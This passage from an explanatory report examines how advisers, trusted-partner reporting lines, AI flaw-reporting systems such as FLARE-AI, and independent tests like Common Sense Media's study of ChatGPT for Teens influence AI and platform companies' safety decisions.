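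News reports also disagree about whom to credit. Reuters mentions the concerns of employees and investors, as do Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) and an AFP story, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The Next Web also mentions the advisers. All four rely on the same *Financial Times* report for the reasons, so the three that leave out the council are not three independent findings that it had no effect.

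The best evidence that the council influenced OpenAI is the company's promise of long-term research on emotional attachment. Emotional attachment was one of the council's two main objections, and neither the investors' worries about reputation nor the engineers' difficulties would require such research. But OpenAI's employees had also raised the subject, and a company can announce more research when it wants to retreat quietly.

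Publicity may have helped too. The *Journal* revealed the council's opposition after OpenAI first postponed the feature and before it said it would do the research. If OpenAI had launched the feature then, it would have been publicly overruling its own experts on a question of suicide risk. The timing fits this explanation, but none of the reports shows that the story changed anyone's mind.

The council's unanimous advice was not enough on its own to stop OpenAI in January. It probably gave a stronger argument to employees and investors who already had doubts. That would be a real contribution, but much less than the power to stop a launch.

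OpenAI and the council kept working together. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI said it was developing Trusted Contact closely with experts from the council. Members who stay after losing an argument can still improve other features, and they can object again if OpenAI revives adult mode. However, their staying also lets OpenAI keep mentioning its expert council in announcements while ignoring the advice it dislikes.

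### Timing, access and the power to refuse

The Amsterdam pilot is a useful comparison mainly because a public body ran it. The three company cases differ more from one another in how the outsiders took part.

| | ECNL and Discord | Be My Eyes and OpenAI | OpenAI's Expert Council on adult mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| When outsiders gave advice | During early design | While testing a working tool | Three months after the public announcement |
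| Contact with technical staff | Direct, along with legal and policy staff | Joint development of the tool | Meetings with the teams it advises |
| Power to refuse | None | Be My Eyes could hold back its own app, but OpenAI controlled the model | None |
| What the public learned | An account from each partner, with no product change named | The complaint and OpenAI's response | The objection, through the press |

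Engagement guides recommend starting early, as the Discord pilot did, but the clearest example of uptake comes from Be My Eyes, whose users were testing a tool that already worked. Part of the reason is that early discussions are vague, a problem ECNL's framework warns about. Early influence is also harder to see than the return of a feature that users complained about losing, because when a company changes an idea before building anything, there is no earlier version to compare with the result. Early advice may therefore do more good than the public record suggests. A group that joins early should ask the company to write down its plan before the first meeting, so that later changes can be checked against it.

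Another problem is that late advice is harder to act on. The council discussed adult mode only after Altman had promised it to the public, staff had worked on it and the company had told the council that it would proceed. The members could have asked OpenAI to bring them proposals before making announcements. That would not have given them a veto, but the company could have changed course more easily.

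Access to engineers seems useful but not sufficient. ECNL had it and can't point to a changed product. Access helps most when the obstacle is a lack of information, as it was for the planners in Arnstein's Denver example. Blind testers knew something about face descriptions that OpenAI needed to learn, and a better tool benefited both sides. The council's members, however, were asking OpenAI to give up a product that Altman thought would increase growth and revenue, and better access to engineers would not have removed that conflict.

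None of the outside groups could stop the developer from releasing its model. Be My Eyes came closest, because it could have withheld Be My AI from its own users. A charity without its own product can't do this, but it can refuse to let a company use its name, which works best before the company announces the partnership.

### Who writes the case reports

Participants wrote most of these accounts, and each had a reason to be positive. Discord was presenting its safety work to its users. ECNL was describing its first corporate partner in a report that ended by inviting other developers to get in touch. ECNL's admission that it lacked decision-making power is more persuasive than its praise, because the admission doesn't help promote the framework.

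The adult-mode dispute is the only case where outsiders can see a serious disagreement, and they know about it from journalists. OpenAI confirmed the delay and the planned research, but the account of the January meeting comes from the *Journal*'s reporting, and sources who describe such a meeting may want credit for their warnings. OpenAI also had a reason to attribute the March delay to priorities, because admitting that its experts had been right would raise the question of why it had not listened in January.

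Projects that fail are also less likely to become case reports. If a company stops answering a charity's emails after two meetings, neither side has much reason to publish an account. The company would look bad, and the charity might lose its chance of working with other developers. ECNL says it can't work with many AI developers because it believes they could not or would not engage meaningfully. Its case reports therefore come from the more willing companies, and nobody can use them to estimate how often such projects succeed.

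Partners could make failures easier to see by agreeing, before they start, to publish a list of the recommendations and the company's answer to each. For Discord, one entry might read: "Test the harassment model on messages labelled by teenagers. Accepted, due in June." Another might record a refusal and the reason. Under ECNL's framework, companies should already record why they reject advice, so publishing the list would add little work. The company could leave out details that would help people evade moderation, and readers would still learn whether it had kept its commitments.

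## Records of lines for reporting harmful content and AI flaws

Case reports cover only the projects that someone chose to write up. A reporting line handles thousands of complaints, and anyone with access to its records can count how many the company answered, how fast, and with what result. The longest such record comes from the Trusted Partner programme at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The programme has given approved organisations a priority reporting line since at least 2018.

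### How a report travels through Meta

In February 2023 the programme had 465 member organisations covering 122 countries. According to Meta's *Bringing local context to our global standards*, the company looks for groups that have experience monitoring social media, are interested in its content policies and are committed to keeping people safe online. Members must normally be nonprofits independent of government control. Meta doesn't pay them for their reports, though it has made donations to some of them.

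Partners report death and rape threats, hacked accounts, impersonation of journalists, hate speech and incitement to violence. They can also ask Meta to restore an account it closed by mistake, or shut down the account of someone police have arrested. Meta relies on partners' local knowledge to apply some of its rules, including the removal of false rumours that are likely to contribute to imminent violence. One partner described posts that named a person and told readers to "go kiss him", which in that country meant "kill him".

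The partner quoted there spoke to Internews, a nonprofit that supports independent media and was an early member of the programme. Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023) also includes Meta's account of how it handles reports. The partner sends a report from an approved email address or through a tool in the app, and gets an automatic receipt. A round-the-clock escalations team ranks the report by urgency, considering any violence or upcoming election in the country. The team may bring in a native speaker, a misinformation specialist or, in borderline cases, the staff who write Meta's content policies. Once these teams agree, Meta might remove or restore the content, disable a hashtag or warn colleagues about a trend. It then tells the partner what it did.

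### What partners told Internews

Internews had been complaining to Meta about slow replies since 2019. In 2021 it proposed a joint review of the programme, and Meta agreed but withdrew the following year. Internews went ahead alone and interviewed, surveyed or spoke informally with 24 partners, about 5% of the total. These partners came from every major region and took part anonymously. Meta declined to tell its other partners about the review, so Internews could approach only organisations it already knew.

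Almost all the partners had waited more than a month for at least one reply, and over a third had waited several months. Internews itself waited 232 days for an answer about posts inciting violence against LGBT people, and Meta then decided that the posts broke no rules. Almost every partner had sent reports that got only an automatic receipt, and two had stopped reporting. Every partner who had used the channel had reported a danger they considered imminent, although Meta had not designed the channel for emergencies.

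After Russia's invasion in 2022, partners in Ukraine usually heard back from Meta within 24 to 72 hours. Partners in Ethiopia regularly waited weeks or months during the Tigray war, although they were reporting similar threats and disinformation through the same channel. Internews concludes that Meta can reply quickly anywhere if it assigns enough staff. That is plausible, since both countries were at war and Meta says it gives priority to countries in crisis. But Internews doesn't give the number of reports from each country, so its evidence can't rule out other explanations, such as a shortage of staff who could read the languages involved.

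Outside Ukraine, the partners with the best experiences often avoided the official channel and messaged people they knew at Meta on WhatsApp or Signal. One regularly had problems resolved the same day. Another found that replies improved dramatically when Meta appointed a new contact for the country. After reading about layoffs at Meta, one partner worried that losing a single employee there would mean no more answers.

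Meta replied that 24 partners could not give "a full or accurate picture" of the programme. It blamed the pandemic for poor service up to 2021 and said it generally expected to deal with reports in one to five days, with unclear reports taking longer. The criticism of the sample is fair, because partners with a grievance may have been keener to take part and Internews had a grievance of its own. But Meta didn't provide the average response time or the share of reports that got a reply. Internews had asked for both figures, and they would have settled much of the argument.

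### Meta's own figures

Meta released some of these numbers after its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, recommended in December 2023 that it assess how well the channel worked. Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel*, last updated in February 2025, compares two quarters.

| Measure | April to June 2022 | April to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of content reported | Over 11,800 | Over 49,200 |
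| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Pieces of content sent to the policy team | Over 40 | Over 600 |

Meta handled four times as much reported content in 2024 but processed it slightly faster. It credits training for partners, better systems and new tools.

These figures and the Internews review can both be right, though they seem to conflict. A median of less than a day means that half of the cases finished within that time, but the slowest ones could have taken much longer. Even in 2024, 19% of cases took more than five days. One partner had told Internews that most of its reports got a response within five days, while about 20% took weeks or never got one. If each case has a 19% chance of taking more than five days, a partner that files ten has an 88% chance of at least one such delay (1 − 0.81¹⁰). Nearly every partner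 could therefore have experienced a long delay even though Meta typically replied quickly.

Some failures may also be missing from Meta's figures. A report that never gets an answer has no response time, so it can't raise the median unless Meta adjusts for it. In 2023, emails from addresses Meta had not approved disappeared without warning to the sender, and presumably nobody counted them. Meta also groups its results by continent, so readers can't check whether Ethiopian partners now get answers as quickly as Ukrainian ones. The programme was still running when Meta (2026) published its latest human rights report, which has a section on it.

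### Fast replies and prevented harm

The case that led to the Oversight Board's recommendation shows that reply speed can reveal little about how long harmful content stays online. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a video of people trying to break into a police cell in Haiti to reach a suspected gang member. Someone in the video called for a lynching. A partner reported it 11 days later, and Meta took another eight days to remove it. The Board agreed that the video broke Meta's rules, but concluded that after such a delay Meta should have left it up as newsworthy. If Meta had replied within an hour of the report, its response statistics would have looked excellent, even though the video had already been online for 11 days.

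A fast reply can also be wrong. One partner reported posts that falsely linked a man to the Islamic State, including one with a doctored picture, and warned that they were dangerous. Meta replied that the posts broke no rules. It removed them only after the man was killed and the partner sent a news article about his death. The partner's account doesn't establish that the posts led to the killing. Meta's refusal would still have counted as a resolved case, and a quick refusal would have lowered the median time.

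Better measures would include how many people saw a post before Meta removed it and how often Meta reversed a refusal. Internews asked what share of reports led to any action, and Meta answered that it doesn't break this down.

The share of reported content sent to the policy team is more informative for a charity that wants to change a rule. It rose from about 0.3% to about 1.2%. Meta says such reports can inform changes to its policies, which would count as uptake, but it doesn't say how many rules it changed.

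### From posts to models

Once Meta deletes a harmful post, the partner can check that it has gone. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so its developer has nothing to delete and must retrain the model, change its instructions or filter its answers. This takes more work, but one successful fix protects every user, whereas copies of a deleted post may remain.

Outsiders also have a harder time confirming the fix. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 5% of attempts. A charity that tries the same prompt 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing only safe answers, and might wrongly conclude that the developer has solved the problem. It would need 59 safe answers in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 5%.

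An AI developer that set up its own partner line could therefore reply promptly and still leave the fault in place for months. Its records would be more useful if they included the date staff reproduced the fault and the failure rates before and after the fix. The staffing lesson from Meta still applies, because someone with the right language and local knowledge has to read the report.

### Proposals borrowed from software security

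Researchers who find a security hole in software have long typically told the company privately, given it time to release a fix and then published the details. Some companies also pay them bounties. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that such disclosure made companies release fixes much sooner.

In 2025, 34 specialists proposed a similar routine for AI. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem.

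Their remedy starts with a standard flaw report. It identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the fault and how to reproduce it, and lists any policies the behaviour breaks. If the fault concerns what a model writes, the report should also include how often the bad output appears, which a helpline can't determine from a single caller's account.

The group also wants every developer to run a disclosure programme that covers safety problems as well as security holes. Reporters should be able to stay anonymous and to talk with the company while it reproduces and fixes the fault. Longpre and Appel note that many companies offer only an email address, which doesn't allow for this. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, developers would also report on their efforts to fix the flaws, so outsiders could look for signs that they had acted on the reports.

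The same proposal includes legal protection because a company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and ordinary testing could breach those terms if they are read strictly. Under a safe harbour, the company would promise not to take legal action against researchers unless it had evidence that they broke its published rules for testing. This promise matters much more to a charity that writes a script to send 200 prompts about self-harm than to a helpline that passes on a caller's story and has done no testing.

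The last proposal is a coordination centre, which would receive each report and send it to everyone affected, including model developers, app makers and government agencies. It would also decide how long to keep a dangerous flaw secret while companies worked on it. A charity could then report a problem with a companion app without knowing which model the app uses. But somebody would have to run and pay for the centre. A secrecy period that suits a software flaw may also be too long when a chatbot is giving dangerous advice every day.

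The 34 writers included people from Google, Microsoft and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, so the proposals are more likely to work for both sides. Others worked for HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bounty programmes and would gain customers if developers took the advice.

AI flaws also resemble software security flaws less closely than the proposals might suggest. A software patch usually either closes a hole or doesn't, but an AI model may fail only some of the time, and people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Researchers tried one solution at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024. Hundreds of participants looked for flaws in a model after reading a description of what it should do. They had to support their reports with statistics, and an independent panel settled disputes between them and the people receiving the reports. Meta's partners have no comparable panel to appeal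 to when the company rejects a report.

### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues then built a reporting system called FLARE-AI, which they released in mid-2026. They began by comparing 12 existing systems, including forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, public databases of AI incidents, and forms from cybersecurity agencies. They found five problems:

1. Many researchers don't know that the forms exist or which one to use.
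2. The forms accept different things. Google's AI bounty, for instance, recognises four types of attack through prompts but accepts reports of only three.
3. The forms ask for anything from 7 pieces of information to 53, yet most leave out details that engineers need, such as how the user reached the model.
4. Developers seldom appear to share reports with competitors, even when the same fault probably affects them too.
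5. Few forms explain what to do about child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence.

Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, which could matter to a whistleblower or to a small charity that a developer funds. The comparison covers what the forms ask for and what their operators say happens afterwards, but not how many reports received a reply or led to a fix. AI developers therefore have no public record comparable even to Meta's incomplete one.

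Between June and August 2025 the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who find flaws wanted a short form, while the companies that receive reports wanted plenty of detail. To serve both, FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions appear next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter who knows more can fill in up to 30, including the model version, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the people affected.

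The consultation changed several details that matter to charities. The form now lets people answer "unknown" when they can't name the model, and it explains technical terms. It also has separate questions about severity for one person and for society. Academic researchers had pointed out that a chatbot's flattery can look trivial in one conversation but do serious harm across millions.

Of the 49 experts, 14 came from academia, nine from AI developers and one from Thorn. The list includes no helpline or other charity that works directly with people who have been harmed. The researchers acknowledge that most of the organisations were North American or European but don't discuss the absence of helplines. A counsellor might have told them that callers often can't remember which version of an app they used, or that a frightened person may not agree to share a transcript.

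Once the form is complete, FLARE-AI produces a report that people and software can read. It suggests recipients based on the system and the type of harm, so one report can go to several developers, a security agency and an incident database. The reporter chooses which ones receive it. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, and reporters who prefer to send a report themselves can download it.

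Most of this routing did not work at launch. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the public version as a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established body that helps companies deal with security flaws. Its specialists review each report and alert the affected companies if they think this is warranted, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also give a flaw a public identification number. This should work well for a method of stealing data from a chatbot, but it is less clear what a cybersecurity team would do with evidence that a chatbot encourages people to starve themselves.

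There seem to be no public figures on how many reports FLARE-AI has delivered or how many flaws developers have fixed as a result. Security researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had found. These tests helped improve the form but couldn't show whether it leads developers to fix more flaws, a question Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. In June 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which would have a federal standards agency develop its own voluntary reporting programme.

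### Reports that involve child sexual abuse material

Suppose a 14-year-old tells a helpline that a classmate used an AI app to make a sexual image of her. A counsellor who saves the image as evidence, or attaches it to a developer's form, may be committing a crime, even with good intentions. Only one of the 12 reporting systems, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on handling such images, although Google directs people to a separate form for illegal content.

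FLARE-AI users answer a question about such material at the beginning. If they answer yes, FLARE-AI stops the report and lists authorities to contact instead, including the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain.

Child-safety organisations had also recommended a separate report. The authorities would receive the evidence, and the separate report would record only that a particular model had produced such material, without images, prompts or detailed descriptions. FLARE-AI blocks these reports, which is safer for the person reporting, but the developer then has to learn about the fault from the authorities or someone else. A helpline could ask the authority whether it will notify the developer, and take legal advice before contacting the company directly.

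### What developers accept from outsiders

Longpre and colleagues looked at the developers' forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some details may have changed. The last column of this table is a judgement about a charity with no security expertise.

| Channel | What it accepts | Compulsory fields | Anonymous reports | Value to the charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI content form | Content that breaks OpenAI's policies | 6–9 | No | Good for a single harmful answer |
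| OpenAI bounty form | Security flaws | 4 | No | Low |
| Anthropic vulnerability form | Security flaws | 5 | Yes | Low |
| Google AI bounty form | Security flaws, with content complaints sent elsewhere | 8–9 | No | Low |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents in any AI system, usually after news coverage | 7 | Yes | Good for a public record |
| FLARE-AI | Any flaw in any AI system | 6 | Yes | Good for preparing a report |

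Most of a charity's concerns fall outside the scope of the short security forms. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a security vulnerability in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* as something that a malicious person could exploit to cause concrete harm soon and that has a specific technical fix. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour, including those that affect users' wellbeing, in a separate category of "behavioral flaws". Dangerous advice about self-harm usually belongs there, because the chatbot can cause this harm without being attacked.

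Bounties can cover such problems. Twitter once offered one for finding bias in the software that cropped users' photos. But the large public bounties mostly pay for security flaws, and Anthropic's bounty for safety flaws is private, so a charity would need an invitation to join. It could ask for one, perhaps together with a researcher who knows how to write the reports.

OpenAI's content form, which the company designed for general users, is the easiest of the four developer forms for a charity to use. But it was also the only one for which Longpre and colleagues found neither a process for sharing reports with other affected organisations nor a route to public disclosure. A charity that uses it should keep its own copy of the evidence and also send anything that shows a pattern to a named person at the company.

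If a company's safe-harbour terms cover only security research, a charity that tests how a chatbot talks about suicide may not be protected. Before running a large test, the charity can write to the company, describe the planned prompts and ask for permission. If the company refuses or doesn't answer, the charity would have to weigh the legal risk of going ahead, and a university partner with its own lawyers might be better placed to take that risk.

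Another weakness of open forms is that AI has made reports very easy to write. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes how machine-written reports are overwhelming security teams and bounty programmes. The same could happen to forms for safety problems, and a genuine report from a helpline would have to wait behind thousands of worthless ones. A partner line like Meta's avoids some of this by accepting reports only from organisations the company has checked. But it also gives the company control over who gets heard quickly, so a developer that set one up would need to keep its public form working too.

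A charity without security expertise can therefore report a harmful answer, but it has little way of knowing whether the report will change anything. Helplines could start to find out by keeping a shared list of what they reported to each developer, when it replied, and whether the chatbot still failed when someone retried the prompts. Internews learned a lot about Meta from only 24 organisations, and a similar number of helplines could produce the first comparable record for AI developers.

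## Before-and-after tests and controlled comparisons

In 2026 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. Its testers used the same prompts both times, sending more than 4,000 in total, about half before the launch and half afterwards.

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and interface features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI promised stronger built-in protections and more controls for parents. Torney and Radesky responded for Common Sense Media the same day in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They liked the idea of a separate mode for teenagers, but asked how long alerts would take to reach parents and how often the system would fail to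 send one.

### How the testers scored the answers

The Youth AI Safety Institute, the part of Common Sense Media that tests AI products, published *ChatGPT for Teens* on 7 October. The report gives results from two rounds of testing, the first from 13 July to 17 August and the second from 25 August to 28 September.

The most useful part of the test used 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, so nobody could adjust the standard after seeing the answers. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent. They recorded whether each answer named a hotline, referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional, mentioned general medical help or suggested talking to a trusted adult.

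| What the answer included | Before launch | After launch | Change, with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | −10 points (±9) |
| A specific professional | 68% | 58% | −10 points (±9) |
| General medical help | 46% | 37% | −9 points (±10) |
| Any of the three above | 77% | 74% | −3 points (±8) |
| A trusted adult | 87% | 94% | +7 points (±6) |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% | −10 points (±7) |

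The institute gives no margins of error. Those in the table treat the two rounds as separate samples of 201 independent answers.

### Whether the falls exceed chance

On that assumption, the falls in hotlines and professional referrals are just large enough to be unlikely to occur by chance. If nothing had changed, a difference as big as the one for hotlines would appear about once in 40 comparisons. But the table contains six comparisons, and neither fall would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that number.

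A better calculation could produce narrower or wider margins. The testers used the same prompts in both rounds, so comparing the two answers to each prompt would probably detect smaller changes. But some prompts were steps in a single escalating conversation, which makes the answers less independent and the true margins wider.

The results for individual topics are much clearer. The share of answers about depression that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. A nonzero share that rounds to 3% requires at least 29 answers, so chance can't plausibly explain so large a drop. The share also fell for mood (44% to 0%), mania (25% to 0%) and psychosis (64% to 32%), but it rose for substance use (4% to 58%).

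This pattern suggests a change in which topics lead ChatGPT to mention a hotline. The overall fall from 33% to 23% therefore depends on the mix of topics. A test with more prompts about drugs would have shown a smaller fall or even a rise. A depression charity and a drugs charity could draw opposite conclusions about the launch from the same test.

For suicide and self-harm, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, while the share that offered any of the three resources stayed at 88%. No answer about eating disorders named a hotline in either round.

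News reports repeated the institute's finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made. This refers to the 26% of answers that included none of the three resources. The figure was already 23% before the launch, and the difference is well within the margin of error, so readers can learn a lot about ChatGPT from this finding but very little about the new mode. Torney, who leads the institute's AI assessments, made a similar point in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), saying the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one.

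Some changes were mixed. Answers became about half as long, which the institute welcomed, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth. Clinicians judged much of the advice sound and some of it better than before, but ChatGPT asked far fewer questions. Before the launch, nearly every answer to a prompt that called for a crisis resource contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% did. Counsellors ask such questions because the reply may show that someone needs an ambulance.

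The testers did not measure how often two people scoring the same answer would agree. Anyone can check whether an answer names a hotline, but scorers could disagree about the quality of its advice.

### What else changed between the rounds

The institute calls the launch a natural experiment, meaning a change that researchers can study but didn't arrange. Such experiments work best with a comparison group that the change didn't affect, and this one had none. The institute acknowledges that it could not separate the effects of the new mode from those of any update to the underlying model between July and late September.

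Three other differences could have affected the results. Shorter answers have less room for a phone number, so a general change in style might explain some of the missing hotlines. The accounts also had ChatGPT's memory feature on, which lets earlier conversations influence later answers. One account in the first round received 990 prompts, while its counterpart in the second received 450, so ChatGPT had different amounts of history to draw on. OpenAI turned on the new eating-disorder alerts only on 10 September, more than two weeks into the second round.

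Sending the same 201 prompts from adult accounts in both rounds could have helped to separate these explanations. If hotlines had become equally rare on those accounts, the teen mode would probably not be the cause. The testers did use accounts registered to 19-year-olds in the second round, but to answer a different question.

What caused ChatGPT's answers matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether the launch helped, but not much to a parent deciding whether a child should use ChatGPT in October, because the child would get the same answers whatever the cause.

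OpenAI disputes even the direction of the change. It says its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s during the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both claims could be true, because OpenAI was describing how much hotline information it displayed, while the institute measured the share of answers that named a hotline when psychiatrists thought a crisis resource was necessary. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources when nobody needed them, including in 27 of 30 answers about ADHD. More displays of that kind would raise OpenAI's total without helping anyone in danger. OpenAI could settle the question by having independent clinicians review a random sample of real conversations, with privacy protections, and publishing how often ChatGPT named a hotline when one was needed.

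### The parental alerts

To test the alerts, the institute opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent account, and had testers play four teenagers in crisis. One character, aged 13, asked how to cut herself more deeply. Another, aged 16, described a year of purging and how she hid it from her family. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert.

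OpenAI replied that alerts don't work until about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. The company said most of the testing may have ended before the controls were active, according to a statement quoted in *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. The institute rechecked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had passed the activation period and still sent no alerts.

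The strength of the result depends on how many accounts "several" was. If three accounts were active and none produced an alert, the system could still send alerts in up to 63% of such cases (the chance of three misses would then be 0.37³, or about 5%). With ten active accounts, the upper limit would be about 26%. Either would be a poor record for a safety alert, but the first would not rule out OpenAI's claim that the test was mostly invalid.

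The institute suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a single message is, because the four alerts that arrived during the wider testing were all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. But those accounts had presumably also been linked for weeks, so slow activation could explain some of the pattern. Testers could separate the two explanations by linking new accounts, asking only homework questions for a week, and then disclosing a crisis.

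The few alerts came faster after the launch. The two in the first round arrived three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message, while the two in the second arrived within an hour of testing on those topics. Four alerts are too few to show an improvement, but they don't support the view that everything got worse.

OpenAI did clearly act on one point in the dispute. After reviewing the institute's draft, it updated a help-centre article to mention the waiting period. The change is small, but it could matter to a parent who links accounts on the night a child is in trouble and assumes the alerts are already working.

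### Age checks, friendship and homework

Teenagers who claim to be adults when they sign up get the teen mode only if OpenAI's software works out their age. To test this, the institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. The testers wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged the age, but the accounts never switched to the teen mode.

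OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to decide, with some extra protections in the meantime. The test lasted seven days, so it shows that a child can tell ChatGPT her age and remain in the adult version for at least a week, but not that the software would never have detected her age. OpenAI's launch announcement said the company would automatically place people in the teen mode if they "state their age is between 13 and 17", and many parents would assume this included saying so in a chat.

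The testers also checked whether a new written rule had affected the model. OpenAI had updated the under-18 section of its Model Spec, which says ChatGPT should not suggest that it has personal feelings for a young user. The institute ran 168 prompts about friendship and similar subjects on a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's, before and after the launch. Most answers were functionally identical. When a tester said friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied in both rounds, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT also refused sexual and romantic roleplay in both rounds, so that protection seems to work but predates the launch.

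OpenAI followed outside advice on homework help and still failed an outside test. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is supposed to guide a teenager through problems instead of simply answering them. The testers found that if a teenager deleted "@study" from the start of a message, ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI told Fried that this was intentional and that it had chosen a flexible design over a lock after consulting education experts and teenagers. The teenagers wanted flexibility, but Common Sense Media, which speaks for worried parents, thinks parents expect a lock.

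### The tester's ties to OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a California bill on children's use of chatbots that the charity Common Sense Media co-sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. After the governor vetoed the bill, each side prepared its own ballot measure. In January 2026 they merged them into one, which Common Sense Media (2026) says it wrote. The measure would have required age checks, independent safety audits, and alerts to parents whose children showed signs of self-harm.

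Other campaigners objected to the partnership. In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. The coalition argued that the measure's protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that it let a company write the rules for its own products. One critic told LAist that changing the measure after voters approved it would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature, even if new dangers appeared.

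In May, Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, whose funders include Anthropic, Pinterest, the OpenAI Foundation and several philanthropists. Common Sense Media (2026) promised that the institute would have complete editorial independence and that current employees of funders could not sit on its board of advisers. The institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* states that a company sees the findings before publication and can point out factual errors, but can't edit or approve the report.

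Five months later the institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", and asked OpenAI to stop marketing the teen mode and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. This is good evidence that the funding did not buy a favourable review. The ratings have not obviously softened over time either. Before the institute existed, Common Sense Media (2025) had rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall, and a few weeks later it rated chatbots unacceptable for mental health support.

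The rating can't show that money had no influence. Funders might affect which products a tester examines, how soon, or which questions it never asks, and readers couldn't see any of this in a harsh report. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, so a bad rating for ChatGPT doesn't test the institute's independence from Anthropic. A better test of the promise would be to follow the ratings of all the funders' products for several years and see what happens to the funding after a bad one.

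Common Sense Media also has reasons to be harsh. It campaigns for legal requirements on age checks and parental alerts, and evidence that the voluntary versions fail helps its case. Fowler (2026), the institute's head of public engagement, wrote about the test in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* and called for ChatGPT to become adults-only. The psychiatrists' prior decisions and the published percentages offer some protection against bias in either direction, because readers who disagree with the rating can still use the numbers.

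The rating involves more judgement. The institute considers how severe and how likely each harm is, and a serious failure can outweigh good results elsewhere. It expects a product to respond properly to at least 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis. ChatGPT missed this standard in both rounds, so it could have earned the same rating without the new mode.

### OpenAI's work with clinicians

A year earlier, in October 2025, OpenAI had published its own before-and-after comparison, with much better results. It reported working with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians to improve how ChatGPT responded to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, and unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot. The clinicians helped define good answers, wrote examples and rated answers from different models. OpenAI then updated the model and measured how often it still fell short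 of the new standard.

OpenAI estimated that such failures fell by 65% to 80% in real use, depending on the topic. It also ran automated tests on difficult conversations. In those about suicide and self-harm, the new model met the standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. The failure rate fell by about 60%, from 23% to 9%.

The clinicians' own ratings showed a smaller improvement. They reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so about a quarter of the judgements could depend on who was rating. The automated test used a different comparison model as well as a different grader, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure the automated grader's error.

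This is better evidence than OpenAI's statements that its advisory council "informed" a feature, because the company published numbers and let clinicians rate the answers. But OpenAI chose the clinicians and the conversations, trained the model towards the standard it had set with them, and then reported the score. A model will usually improve on the standard its developer trained it to meet, so the score doesn't show whether the model would also improve on a standard that someone else wrote.

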